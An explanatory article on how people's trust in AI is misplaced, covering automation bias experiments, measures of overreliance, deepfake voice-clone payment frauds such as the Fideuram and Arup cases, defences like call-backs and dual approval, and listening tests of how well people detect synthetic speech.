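# How People's Trust in AI Is Exploited: Deepfakes, Overreliance and the Calibration of Confidence

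## What trust, reliance and calibration mean

AI can lead people to misplace their trust in two ways. They may believe a faked source, as when a fraudster phones a company's finance office with a voice clone, which is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person, and asks for a payment in the chief executive's name. They may also rely too much on a real AI system. A pilot, doctor or customer may know that advice comes from a computer and still follow it more often than its accuracy warrants.

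These are different mistakes. The employee who pays the fraudster may be right to trust the chief executive, and is wrong only about who is speaking. The pilot who follows a faulty computer knows the source but overestimates its reliability, at least on that occasion. Most of the vocabulary for the pilot's mistake comes from research on autopilots, ships and factories in the 1990s and early 2000s, and AI researchers still use it.

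### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that a source or system will serve them well when they could be harmed. Someone who does not depend on the source or system for anything has no need to trust it. This definition is close to the one in *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which describes trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable.

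Reliance is what a person does with advice or output, whatever they say they believe. Overreliance means following an AI system when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting its output when it is right. Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) calls much the same failures misuse and disuse. Lee and See cite real cases of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit.

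According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often occur because designers ignore how rare the event is. Suppose an alarm catches every engine fault and goes off wrongly in only 1% of checks on healthy engines. If one check in 10,000 involves a real fault, a million checks will produce 100 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm will be right about 99 times in 100, but will also miss the real faults.

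Calibrated trust rises and falls with the actual reliability of the system, case by case. Where trust exceeds what the system can do, Lee and See speak of overtrust, and where it falls short, of distrust. Getting the average right is not enough. A person who trusts a system equally on its best and its worst tasks has what they call poor resolution: large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. (Models can have calibration too. A calibrated model is one whose stated confidence matches how often it is right, and researchers have separate formulas for measuring that.)

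### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. In *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of airline cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used the term for two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss something because the machine did not flag it. They make a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

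The most informative experiment, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a final report to NASA, used students rather than pilots. Eighty undergraduates "flew" a simple simulator on a personal computer, using a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol on a moving target. They also watched gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could miss events or give faulty prompts, but that the gauges and map were always accurate. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, missed six and gave a wrong prompt for six.

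Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events for which it gave no prompt, or 41%. Students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. When the aid gave a wrong prompt, students followed it 3.92 times out of six, or 65%, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Almost a quarter of them followed all six wrong prompts, and only one student followed none. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), an account of the version that appeared in a journal in 1999, has the same three percentages. (Skitka's discussion puts the aided group's accuracy on the unflagged events at 65%, but the averages work out at 59%.)

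The omission result is stronger than the commission result. Students with and without the aid faced identical events, so general carelessness cannot explain the gap between them, and having the aid must have made people watch less. The commission figure has no comparison group, because students without the aid had no wrong prompts to follow. It measures only how often students followed wrong prompts in a task with nothing at stake.

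The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. Judging roughly from Skitka's averages, students with the aid gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and lost about 6 on the 12 where it failed. Anyone who looked only at total accuracy would have called the aid a success and missed the errors it introduced.

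Professional pilots did no better when the same research group tested them in a simulator with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers reminded the pilots that five other indicators of an engine fire were available, then had the crew alert system report a fire that did not exist. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, according to Aviation Today. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

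Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, recounts that some pilots also remembered several other indicators confirming the fire, none of which had been present, and cited them to justify the shutdown. Asking people whether they checked a machine's output may therefore be an unreliable way to find out.

Skitka and colleagues tried several remedies in a second experiment, with 144 students who flew alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member made no reliable difference to either kind of error, and neither did telling participants that they must verify every prompt or adding the word "Verify" to the prompts. Some students were told before the flight that people tend to over-rely on such aids and make these two kinds of error. They followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong prompts (43%), against 3.84 for students with the ordinary training, but the explanation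 did not reduce omissions. Accountability may also help. Mosier mentions that pilots who felt more accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But this is a correlation, and careful pilots may simply be the ones who feel accountable.

Part of the cause is that checking takes effort. The students in the first experiment who made more errors of both kinds tended to agree that the aid let them off-load responsibility. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that people monitor automation poorly when other work competes for their attention, that this happens to experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not fix it. Romeo and Conti's review of 35 studies, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025), draws on earlier reviews to add that the harder it is to verify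 that a system is working correctly, the more likely people are to trust it too much.

The word "overreliance" can mislead because the behaviour it describes has so many causes. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object that the term reflects a misunderstanding of why people make mistakes with computer aids, and that it leads organisations towards training and procedural changes, which do not address every cause. The objection is strongest for omissions. Someone who misses an event the machine did not flag may never have judged the machine reliable, or judged it at all. The machine's prompts may just have drawn their eyes elsewhere. The word is best used to describe what someone did, without implying a reason.

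### Why people use what they do not trust

Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance without fully determining it. Researchers therefore cannot simply measure one and infer the other. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape a person's trust, trust shapes what the person intends to do, and the person acts on that intention only if circumstances permit. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect the choice, whatever a person thinks of the machine.

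Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, found that students relied on AI even though they trusted human teachers more. They interviewed eight computer science graduate students for 60 to 75 minutes each and had them compare explanations of electrical engineering, some by humans and some by AI, some right and some wrong. The students considered teaching assistants and instructors more credible but avoided asking them for fear of being judged or looking incompetent. They expected AI to fabricate answers, reason shallowly and get mathematics wrong, but they used it anyway. One admitted, "I use it way more than I probably should." They turned to AI because nobody would see them ask and because it was always available; another student explained that it was the only option at two in the morning.

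Eight interviews cannot show how common this is, and the researchers recorded what students said about their habits rather than observing them. The flight experiments provide some evidence of behaviour. Skitka's students guessed that about 82% of their aid's prompts were correct, when 94% were, yet they still followed most of the wrong ones. The pilots acted on an inference that they then rejected in writing.

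This affects which remedies are likely to work. A notice that AI makes mistakes would have told the students in Pal and colleagues' study nothing new. If people use a system because it is quick and private, lowering their opinion of it may not change how much they use it, and raising their opinion of a human expert will not get them to consult one.

People don't consistently favor or reject advice from algorithms. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described algorithm aversion, in which people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes tended to choose a human forecaster instead, even when the algorithm had been more accurate. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore reported an opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, in which people gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Both findings can be true because the aversion appeared in people who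 had just seen an algorithm fail. Pal and colleagues note that the same person may show both patterns in different contexts.

### A hundred cases

In a hypothetical example of how these terms fit together, a person makes 100 decisions, each with two possible answers, and sees an AI system's answer before choosing. The AI is right in 80 cases and wrong in 20. The person follows it in 76 of the cases where it is right and 15 of the cases where it is wrong.

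| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person follows the AI | 76 | 15 | 91 |
| Person rejects the AI | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The person accepts 15 of the AI's 20 wrong answers, so overreliance is 75%, and rejects 4 of its 80 right answers, so underreliance is 5%. With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one means choosing the right one, so the person is correct in 76 + 5 = 81 cases. That is only one more than the AI alone, because the person corrects five of the AI's errors but introduces four new ones.

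None of this is visible in the agreement rate, which is 91%. Agreement is still commonly counted, and *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) points out that researchers have used it to measure both trust calibration and appropriate reliance. Two other people could also agree with the AI 91 times. One follows all 80 right answers and 11 of the wrong ones, and is correct in 89 cases. The other follows 71 of the right answers and all 20 wrong ones, and is correct in 71 cases, fewer than the 80 they would have got right by always following the AI.

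Someone who rejected nine answers at random would throw out about seven right ones and two wrong ones, and finish near 75% correct. The person in the table does better than that, so they have some sense of when the AI is wrong, but not much. Skitka's students were in a similar position. They responded correctly to 94% of the events that the aid had flagged properly, but followed 65% of its wrong prompts. Their overall score of 88.67 was almost the same as that of the aid, which was right on 88 events.

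To do better, a person has to recognise the bad cases, and exposure to a system does not guarantee that. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK 15 AI assessments of skin lesions each and compared their trust with the AI's performance. Participants' judgements did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, but they never learned which assessments were correct, so they had little to learn from. Of five introductions to the system, only one reliably affected case-by-case calibration. It disclosed the system's limitations by showing how slightly blurring or rotating a photograph could change the AI's output.

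Every figure in the table depends on somebody knowing which answers were right, and Benk and Sokol doubt that this holds for many of the decisions people now bring to AI. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. In the table, this would count as a correct recommendation that the hiker was right to follow, but the shortest path may have been the wrong thing to look for. Benk and Sokol argue that researchers have stretched trust calibration beyond its scope by applying it where goals and outcomes are only partly knowable. The counts are more reliable when a case has an answer that can be checked, such as whether an engine is on fire.

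## Cloned executives in payment fraud

In CEO fraud, criminals pose as a senior executive and persuade someone in the company to send them money. They do not need to break into an account, because the victim is authorised to make payments. Criminals ran this fraud by email long before they had AI, and a common defence was to phone the executive if a message looked odd. Voice clones weaken that defence, because a call that seems to confirm the request may now also come from the criminals.

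### Fideuram, February 2026

Fideuram is the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's largest lender, and manages about €450 billion. In February 2026 its chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive. The sender asked for urgent transfers so that the group would not miss a financial deal abroad. According to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), the impostor said technical problems kept Intesa from paying directly, which explained why the request had come to a subsidiary. The total was close to €100 million, a normal amount for a deal of that kind.

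Molesini then received a phone call, apparently from the managing partner of the Italian branch of A&O Shearman, an international law firm. He knew the lawyer personally and recognised the voice, but the fraudsters had cloned it, and the real lawyer knew nothing about the matter. The fraudsters followed up with emails that looked like the law firm's, giving details of the companies and foreign accounts that were to receive the money, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026). On the chairman's instruction, the finance director sent about €95 million, most of it to China and Hong Kong.

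In these accounts the fraudsters used AI for only one step. They impersonated the chief executive only in text, and used a cloned voice for the person who confirmed the request.

Fideuram soon noticed irregularities and alerted banks and authorities in several countries. A Chinese bank blocked more than €40 million and sent it back. Milan prosecutors, working with magistrates in Lisbon, traced another €13 million to a Portuguese bank, and a judge ordered its seizure. The fraudsters had already turned much of the rest into cryptocurrency. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) reports that roughly €53 million was recovered and about €36 million is missing, which leaves €6 million of the €95 million unexplained. The gap may come from rounding, since the figures add up if the Chinese bank returned €46 million.

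Molesini resigned on 12 March, citing personal reasons. Prosecutors are not investigating him or any other Fideuram executive.

Most of this story comes from press reports, not court papers. The newspaper Corriere della Sera published it first, and il Giornale and Il Post retell its account, so their agreement adds little evidence. Reuters relied on two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment. The judicial steps are easier to check because il Giornale names the lawyer who filed the bank's complaint, the two prosecutors handling it and the judge who ordered the seizure. But none of the three reports quotes a court document, and the details of the message and the phone call have not yet been tested in court.

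One of Reuters' sources added that the prosecutors are investigating a foreign national living outside Europe. The next day, il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026) reported that similar frauds had hit two more banks, for €24 million and €2 million.

### The New York indictment

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced charges against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. The announcement, the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), calls AI "super intelligence". Prosecutors allege that the three men and others took more than $129 million from companies around the world. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) dates the alleged scheme from July 2024 to February 2026.

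The alleged method resembles the one used at Fideuram, although none of these reports connects the two cases. An employee, often in the accounts department, would receive an email in the chief executive's name asking for help with a confidential transaction. The fraudsters then phoned or video-called the employee, using AI to imitate the executive's voice and sometimes face. The fake executive told the employee to contact a lawyer at a large international firm who was supposedly working on the deal. The lawyer, also fake, told the employee to wire the money, which the group allegedly converted into cryptocurrency.

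The false executive supplied the authority and the reason for secrecy, then handed the employee to an apparent professional who dealt with the bank details, so the executive never had to ask for the payment. Prosecutors say that Soall mostly played British lawyers and kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". According to *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026), the script was meant to persuade victims not to discuss the calls with colleagues. Hazan and Sheetrit allegedly laundered the proceeds.

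The indictment lists six victims by type and location, with exact losses.

| Victim | Alleged loss |
|---|---|
| Financial technology company, United Kingdom | $11,578,474 |
| Pet food company, Florida | $5,242,747 |
| Hospital system, Missouri | $4,829,580 |
| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | $4,639,918 |
| Hospital system, California | $2,968,497 |
| Bank, Rhode Island | $2,684,580 |

These losses come to about $31.9 million, a quarter of the alleged total. The group targeted thousands of companies, according to *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. If so, most attempts may well have failed, but the scheme could still be profitable because a single success brought in millions.

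All of this is alleged, and the men are presumed innocent. Police arrested them in Spain and the United Kingdom between June and September 2026, and the United States has requested their extradition. Each faces seven counts of fraud, identity theft and money laundering, with a combined maximum sentence of 104 years in prison. *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Sheetrit's lawyers deny the charges.

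Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) notes that the prosecutors' announcement does not name the tools or explain how the imitation worked. The case is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the fakes. An employee in Missouri who had never spoken to a particular London lawyer had no voice to compare with the caller's, so a confident actor with a script might have been enough.

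### What the fraudsters borrowed

The best-known earlier case took place in early 2024 at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm. (Il Post's brief account calls the company a financial institution.) An employee received a message about a confidential transaction and became suspicious. The fraudsters then invited the employee to a video conference, where a deepfake of the chief financial officer confirmed the request. Hong Kong police said the other colleagues on the call were also fake. The employee sent about $25 million in 15 transfers and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

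| | Fideuram | New York indictment (alleged) | Arup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Chief executive of the parent company | Chief executive | Chief financial officer |
| Secrecy | None reported | Confidential deal, and a script against talking to colleagues | Confidential transaction |
| Urgency | Group would miss a deal abroad | None reported | None reported |
| Second voice | Lawyer whom the chairman knew | Lawyer at an international firm | Colleagues on the video call |

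The executive's authority gives the employee a reason to obey. Secrecy stops the employee from consulting colleagues who might object, and it seems natural because real acquisitions are often secret. *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) describes a case from October 2024 in which someone impersonating the chief executive of a New York investment firm told an employee that the companies in the deal required a nondisclosure agreement. Urgency leaves the employee less time to ask anyone.

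The second voice gives victims the impression that they have already checked. Arup's employee did have doubts, which fraud training usually aims to produce, but the fraudsters answered them with more evidence. The same criminals controlled all the other participants on the call, so what looked like independent confirmation from several people was no better evidence than one person's word.

Heaton argues that the false lawyer matters more than the deepfake, because a request that seems to have passed through a law firm looks as if professionals have already approved it. Heaton sells advice on payment procedures and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the Fideuram case supports it. A text message and one familiar voice were apparently enough to convince a bank's chairman.

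### What the loss figures leave out

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted AI-related complaints separately in its report for 2025. Victims filed more than 22,000 of them and reported losses of about $893 million. Losses from all internet crime in the report were nearly $21 billion. The AI figure includes investment scams and other frauds as well as executive impersonation, so it is not an estimate of losses to voice clones alone.

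The FBI's figure also depends on what victims know. An employee who never learns that a voice was synthetic will report an ordinary fraud, while someone who wrongly suspects AI may report one as AI-related. The figure leaves out failed attempts and frauds that companies keep quiet to protect their reputations. Losses outside the United States, such as Fideuram's, may never be reported to the FBI.

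Heaton cites the half-year report of UK Finance, the British banks' trade association, which breaks down authorised push payment fraud by type. In this kind of fraud, criminals trick victims into sending the money themselves. Losses rose 22% to £316 million in the first half of 2026. CEO fraud accounted for only £3.3 million, but that was more than double the earlier figure, and it had the highest average loss per case of any type. Invoice and mandate fraud, in which someone pretends that a supplier's bank details have changed, cost £18.7 million. The categories are based on the criminal's story, not the technology, so the figures don't separate cloned voices from forged emails.

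The CEO fraud total is also small enough that one large case can change it greatly. The British company in the New York indictment allegedly lost $11.6 million, more than twice what UK Finance recorded for the whole category in those six months. A doubling may therefore reflect a few large thefts rather than a general rise.

### How much a familiar voice proves

A familiar voice is evidence that a caller is genuine only to the extent that impostors fail to imitate it. In a hypothetical example, a group of companies receives 1,000 phone calls in which the chief executive seems to ask for a large, unusual payment, and 900 are genuine and 100 are fraudulent. The voice sounds right to the employee in 98% of the genuine calls. In the other 2%, a bad line or a heavy cold makes it sound wrong.

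If an impostor sounded right 2% of the time before voice cloning, the employees would hear a familiar voice from 882 genuine callers and two fraudsters. If a good clone raises that figure to 80%, which listening tests suggest is plausible, they would hear a familiar voice from the same 882 genuine callers and 80 fraudsters.

| How often impostors sound right | Genuine callers who sound right | Fraudsters who sound right | Chance that a familiar voice is a fraudster's |
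|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 882 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 80% | 882 | 80 | 8.3% |

Before the employee hears anything, the chance of fraud is 10%. Hearing a familiar voice lowers that chance to about 0.23% in the first case and barely changes it in the second.

Bayes' rule gives the same result. The odds that the caller is genuine after hearing the voice equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of hearing a familiar voice from a genuine caller divided by the chance of hearing one from an impostor. Starting odds of 9 to 1 become 441 to 1 with a ratio of 98/2, or 49, and 11 to 1 with a ratio of 98/80, or about 1.2.

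In both cases the employee hears a voice that sounds right, as nearly all genuine callers do. People who learned to trust familiar voices before cloning cannot tell from the call itself that a familiar voice has lost most of its value as evidence. On a transfer of €1 million, the expected loss from paying at once rises from about €2,300 to about €83,000.

A second familiar voice adds little evidence that the request is genuine. Suppose the employee also knows the lawyer, and the percentages are the same for the second call. Both voices would sound right in about 864 of the genuine cases and 64 of the fraudulent ones, so the chance of fraud falls only from 8.3% to 6.9%. An employee who still assumed that impostors rarely succeed would multiply the odds that the request was genuine by 49 twice, putting them at more than 21,000 to 1. Both calculations treat the second clone's success as independent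 of the first's. Fraudsters who can make one good clone can probably make another, so the second voice is probably even weaker evidence than the 6.9% figure suggests.

### Why calling back works

The usual advice is to hang up and call the executive on a number the company already has. This check does not depend on how anyone sounds. To pass it, a fraudster must control the executive's real phone line or get the real executive to confirm a payment they never requested.

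To continue the invented example, suppose a genuine executive answers and confirms 95% of the time, and fraudsters get past the check 1% of the time. Of the 882 genuine requests in which the voice sounded right, 838 now pass. Fewer than one of the 80 fraudulent requests does, so the chance that a passing request is fraudulent drops from 8.3% to about 0.1%. If the clones were perfect and all 100 fraudsters sounded right, one would pass, and the chance would still be about 0.1%. Better cloning software makes almost no difference because the employee is no longer judging the voice.

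The source of the phone number is critical. If the employee rings a number from the suspicious message, an accomplice answers and confirms the request every time. A genuine contact would also confirm it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the call proves nothing. In the alleged New York scheme, employees who contacted the lawyer at the false executive's direction may have thought they were checking the request, but that contact was part of the scheme. Heaton recommends finding a law firm's number independently, on its own website or in a regulator's register, and ringing the switchboard.

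The rule should also apply to every large or unusual request, whether or not it seems suspicious. Skilled fraudsters try to remove suspicion, as they did at Arup, so checking only when someone feels uneasy will miss the most convincing calls. A general rule makes it easier for a junior employee to question a chief executive, because the employee is not accusing anyone. Heaton adds that nobody should get into trouble for the delay that checking causes.

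### Why a second approver works, and when it does not

Under dual approval, two people must agree before the money leaves. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that fraudsters deceive their chosen employee half the time. A second person, who has not spoken to the fraudsters, checks each payment independently and wrongly approves one fraudulent payment in five. Only 10% of the attempts then succeed. A new payee in Hong Kong and a missing contract may be enough for the second person to stop the payment, even if they don't recognise a deepfake or know that there was a call.

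But if the second person signs whatever the first has approved, the success rate stays at 50%. At Fideuram, the chairman gave the instruction and the finance director carried it out, and the reports do not mention any independent check by the director. Adding a second crew member made no reliable difference in Skitka's flight simulator either. Two signatures help only if the second person has the authority to refuse and looks at something other than the first person's confidence, which is difficult when the first person is the chairman.

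Heaton's version of the rule deals with part of this problem. It requires two named approvers for any first payment to a new account, even in a confidential deal, and one of them must not have taken the original request. The fraudsters' demand for secrecy then works against them, because they have good reason to keep the second approver out, whereas a real director can tell that person about a secret deal.

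At the New York investment firm in Edelson's report, the targeted employee had already authorised a transfer of $2.85 million when the operations department stopped it. Edelson does not explain what the department noticed. The case shows that a company can still stop a payment after fraudsters have completely deceived an employee, but one near miss cannot establish how often a second check succeeds.

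These controls take time, most of it spent on genuine requests. In the example, companies would make 882 calls to real executives to catch 80 frauds. If only one request in 1,000 were fraudulent, the chance of fraud after hearing a familiar voice would be about 0.08%, and nearly every call-back would seem pointless to the person making it. Even so, the expected loss on a €1 million transfer would be about €800, much more than the cost of a phone call. On a €1,000 invoice it would be less than €1. It therefore makes sense to base the call-back rule on the size of the payment and whether the payee is new.

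Delay also helps when both checks fail. A receiving bank can often freeze stolen money if it hears about the fraud while the money is still in the account, as Il Post explains, and this is how Fideuram got back most of what it recovered. The money is much harder to trace once the fraudsters have converted it into cryptocurrency.

Call-backs protect payments that an employee decides to make, but they do not stop criminals who get inside the payment system, for example by hijacking a company's AI tool, and send the money themselves. Heaton notes that in November 2026 Indian authorities warned banks and financial technology firms about AI-assisted attackers who were doing this. A second approval can still help if the attackers cannot grant it themselves, so Heaton would require two people for any change to who can approve payments.

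## Listening and viewing tests: how well people tell synthetic media from real

Researchers test whether people can recognise deepfakes by playing them a mix of real and synthetic clips and asking which are which. In recent tests of speech and video, people have typically been right about two thirds to three quarters of the time. That is better than guessing, but not reliable enough for a company to safely base a large payment on. The tests also measure how often people mistake a genuine recording for a fake, which fraud statistics leave out.

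### The Fraunhofer listening game

The largest listening test comes from Fraunhofer AISEC, a German institute for applied cybersecurity research. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) describes an online game in which players heard one English clip at a time, replayed it as often as they liked and chose "real" or "fake". The game then showed them the correct answer and an automatic detector's classification. The analysis covers 35,532 judgements by the 1,768 people who played at least five rounds. The fakes came from 138 systems that turn text into speech or convert one speaker's voice into another's.

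The game reused the design of an earlier one with 472 players and 13 systems, which Müller, Pizzi and Williams (2021) reported in *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes*. Players caught nearly the same share of fakes in 2026 as in 2021 (71.2% compared with 72.9%), but the share of real recordings they correctly accepted fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong call this a "skepticism shift". They think people hear the flaws in synthetic speech as well as before but have come to distrust genuine speech.

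How many fakes the players caught in 2026 depended heavily on the type of system.

| Source of the fakes | Share that players caught |
|---|---|
| Commercial services, such as ElevenLabs | 61.3% |
| Autoregressive language models, which predict speech piece by piece | 65.9% |
| Sequence-to-sequence models, an older design | 75.4% |
| Flow-matching models, which turn noise into speech in steps | 76.8% |
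| ASVspoof 5, a public test set for detectors | 85.9% |

Players caught fakes made with flow matching, a recent design, more often than those from older sequence-to-sequence models, so newer designs are not always harder to spot. The two hardest types to spot are also among the easiest to obtain. Players caught 65.4% of the fakes from those two types combined and 74.9% of the rest, so they did worse on the systems a fraudster is most likely to use than you would expect from the steady average for all fakes.

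Accuracy rose slightly with practice, from 67.0% in players' first five rounds to 71.0% among those who had played more than 15 rounds, and levelled off after about 20. Only 136 people were still playing at round 50, so part of that gain may come from weaker players giving up.

The players chose to take part, and people who seek out a deepfake-spotting game may be more suspicious or skilled than the average employee. Most were young. They listened on their own equipment. The game was anonymous, so the researchers could not tell whether anyone had played in both years.

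### Sensitivity and bias

Accuracy on fakes alone is a poor measure of how well a person can tell fake clips from real ones, because someone who called every clip fake would catch all the fakes and be wrong about every real recording. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates that ability from a person's tendency to answer "fake" or "real".

Signal detection theory assumes that each clip gives the listener an impression of how fake it sounds. Impressions from real clips form a bell curve, and impressions from fakes form another of the same width with a higher average. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the listener can only guess.

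The listener also needs a cut-off above which to answer "fake". The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the two curves to that cut-off. The listener leans towards "fake" if c is negative and towards "real" if it is positive.

If H is the share of fakes that people call fake, F is the share of real clips that they call fake, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations, then:

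d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

In 2021 H was 0.729 and F was 0.273 (1 − 0.727). Their z values were 0.61 and −0.60, so d′ was about 1.21 and c about 0. In 2026 H was 0.712 and F was 0.359. Their z values were 0.56 and −0.36, so d′ was 0.92 and c was −0.10.

Players in 2026 were slightly more willing to answer "fake", as Müller and Choong argue, but they were also worse at telling fakes from real speech. If only their willingness to answer "fake" had changed, players who mistook 35.9% of real clips for fakes would have caught about 80% of the fakes, but they caught 71.2%. If only their ability to tell the two apart had fallen, they would have scored about 67.7% on both kinds of clip. By this estimate, reduced ability accounts for about 5 of the 8.6 percentage points that players lost on real speech, and greater willingness to answer "fake" accounts for the other 3.6.

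### What else changed between the two games

Even the smaller shift may not reflect distrust, because the clips differed between the two years. In 2021 all the real speech came from ASVspoof 2019, a collection made for testing detectors. In 2026 it came from three collections: LJSpeech, in which one person reads aloud; In-the-Wild, which contains recordings of celebrities and other public figures; and ASVspoof 5. Poor sound quality could make a genuine recording seem fake even to someone who isn't particularly suspicious of AI. Müller and Choong have released their data, including the source of every clip, so other researchers can check whether one collection lowered the average.

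Players may also have learned to say "fake" from the game itself. It was designed to use equal numbers of real and fake clips, but accuracies of 64.1% on real clips and 71.2% on fakes give the reported overall accuracy of 68.7% only if about 65% of the judgements were about fakes. If players heard that mixture and saw the right answer after every round, leaning towards "fake" was sensible.

The 2021 players also had more practice. They averaged 32 rounds each, against 20 in 2026, and the 2021 analysis excluded anyone with fewer than ten. Among 2021 players who completed at least 20 rounds, accuracy rose from 67% in the first ten rounds to 80% afterwards. Beginners in 2026 also scored 67%, but practised players reached only 71%. Regular players in 2021 may have improved more because they kept encountering the same 13 systems and learned their quirks, which is much harder with 138.

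The accuracy on fakes depends partly on the game's design, because the game chose harder systems more often. In 2021, its rule would have picked a system that players caught 55% of the time about 12 times as often as one they caught 99% of the time. This avoided wasting rounds on obvious fakes, but neither 72.9% nor 71.2% is therefore the average for a random selection of systems. To test whether listeners themselves have changed, researchers would have to play the 2021 clips to new people.

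### Videos, newsreaders and scam scripts

Two smaller studies from 2026 found the opposite tendency. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, Chen and Goh (2026) showed 195 people aged 21 to 40 four short videos of public figures, two real and two deepfakes. Participants classified 76% of the videos correctly, including 79% of the real ones and 72% of the fakes. Their average confidence on a five-point scale was nearly the same for real videos (3.57) and fakes (3.56), even though they made more mistakes on the fakes.

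For *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), Gohsen, Libera and colleagues cloned the voices of four BBC and NBC newsreaders. Their 30 participants heard a genuine sample of each voice, then judged whether clips were real or cloned, 24 with no other task and 24 while watching numbers on a screen and pressing a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. Accuracy was 68% without the number task and 66% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. But the number task was easy, and only 11 of the 30 found the clips easier to judge without it, so the experiment cannot show how well someone would detect a cloned voice while hurrying to complete a €95 million transfer.

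The same people scored 75% when news footage accompanied the voice, even though the newsreader never appeared on screen. The footage may have helped them concentrate. Practice may also have helped, since the clips with footage came last, after 48 rounds, although Gohsen and colleagues found no significant improvement between the first and second blocks of clips.

The formulas used for the Fraunhofer games also apply to these results. The newsreader row combines the clips with and without the number task.

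| Test | Fakes called fake | Real clips called fake | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraunhofer game, 2021 | 72.9% | 27.3% | 1.21 | 0.00 |
| Fraunhofer game, 2026 | 71.2% | 35.9% | 0.92 | −0.10 |
| Newsreaders, audio only | 63% | 30% | 0.86 | +0.10 |
| Videos of public figures | 72% | 21% | 1.40 | +0.11 |

Participants in the last two rows were more likely to accept a fake than to reject a real clip, which is not what one would expect if a general distrust of recordings had taken hold by 2026. The comparison is loose because the clips, participants and format all differ, but it suggests that the lean towards "fake" depends on the test and is not a settled public attitude.

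*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested synthetic speech in a setting closer to real fraud. The researchers wrote the openings of four scam calls, such as a bank asking for a card's security code, and had both synthetic voices and hired speakers deliver them. Twenty-two people heard 16 clips and classified 37.5% correctly, which the researchers describe as worse than chance. But participants could answer "unsure", and the researchers counted that as wrong. If a quarter of the answers were "unsure", guessing on the rest would average 37.5% correct overall. The d′ of about 0 also suggests guessing.

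The participants' explanations help show why they failed. Many treated "um", pauses and breathing as signs of a human speaker, and a smooth or flat delivery as a sign of AI. The researchers had written the same hesitations into every script, so the synthetic voices hesitated in the same places as the human ones. "Human" was the most common answer for six of the eight synthetic clips, and "AI" was the most common answer for five of the eight human clips. The roughly 41% of participants who had attended cybersecurity training did about as badly as everyone else.

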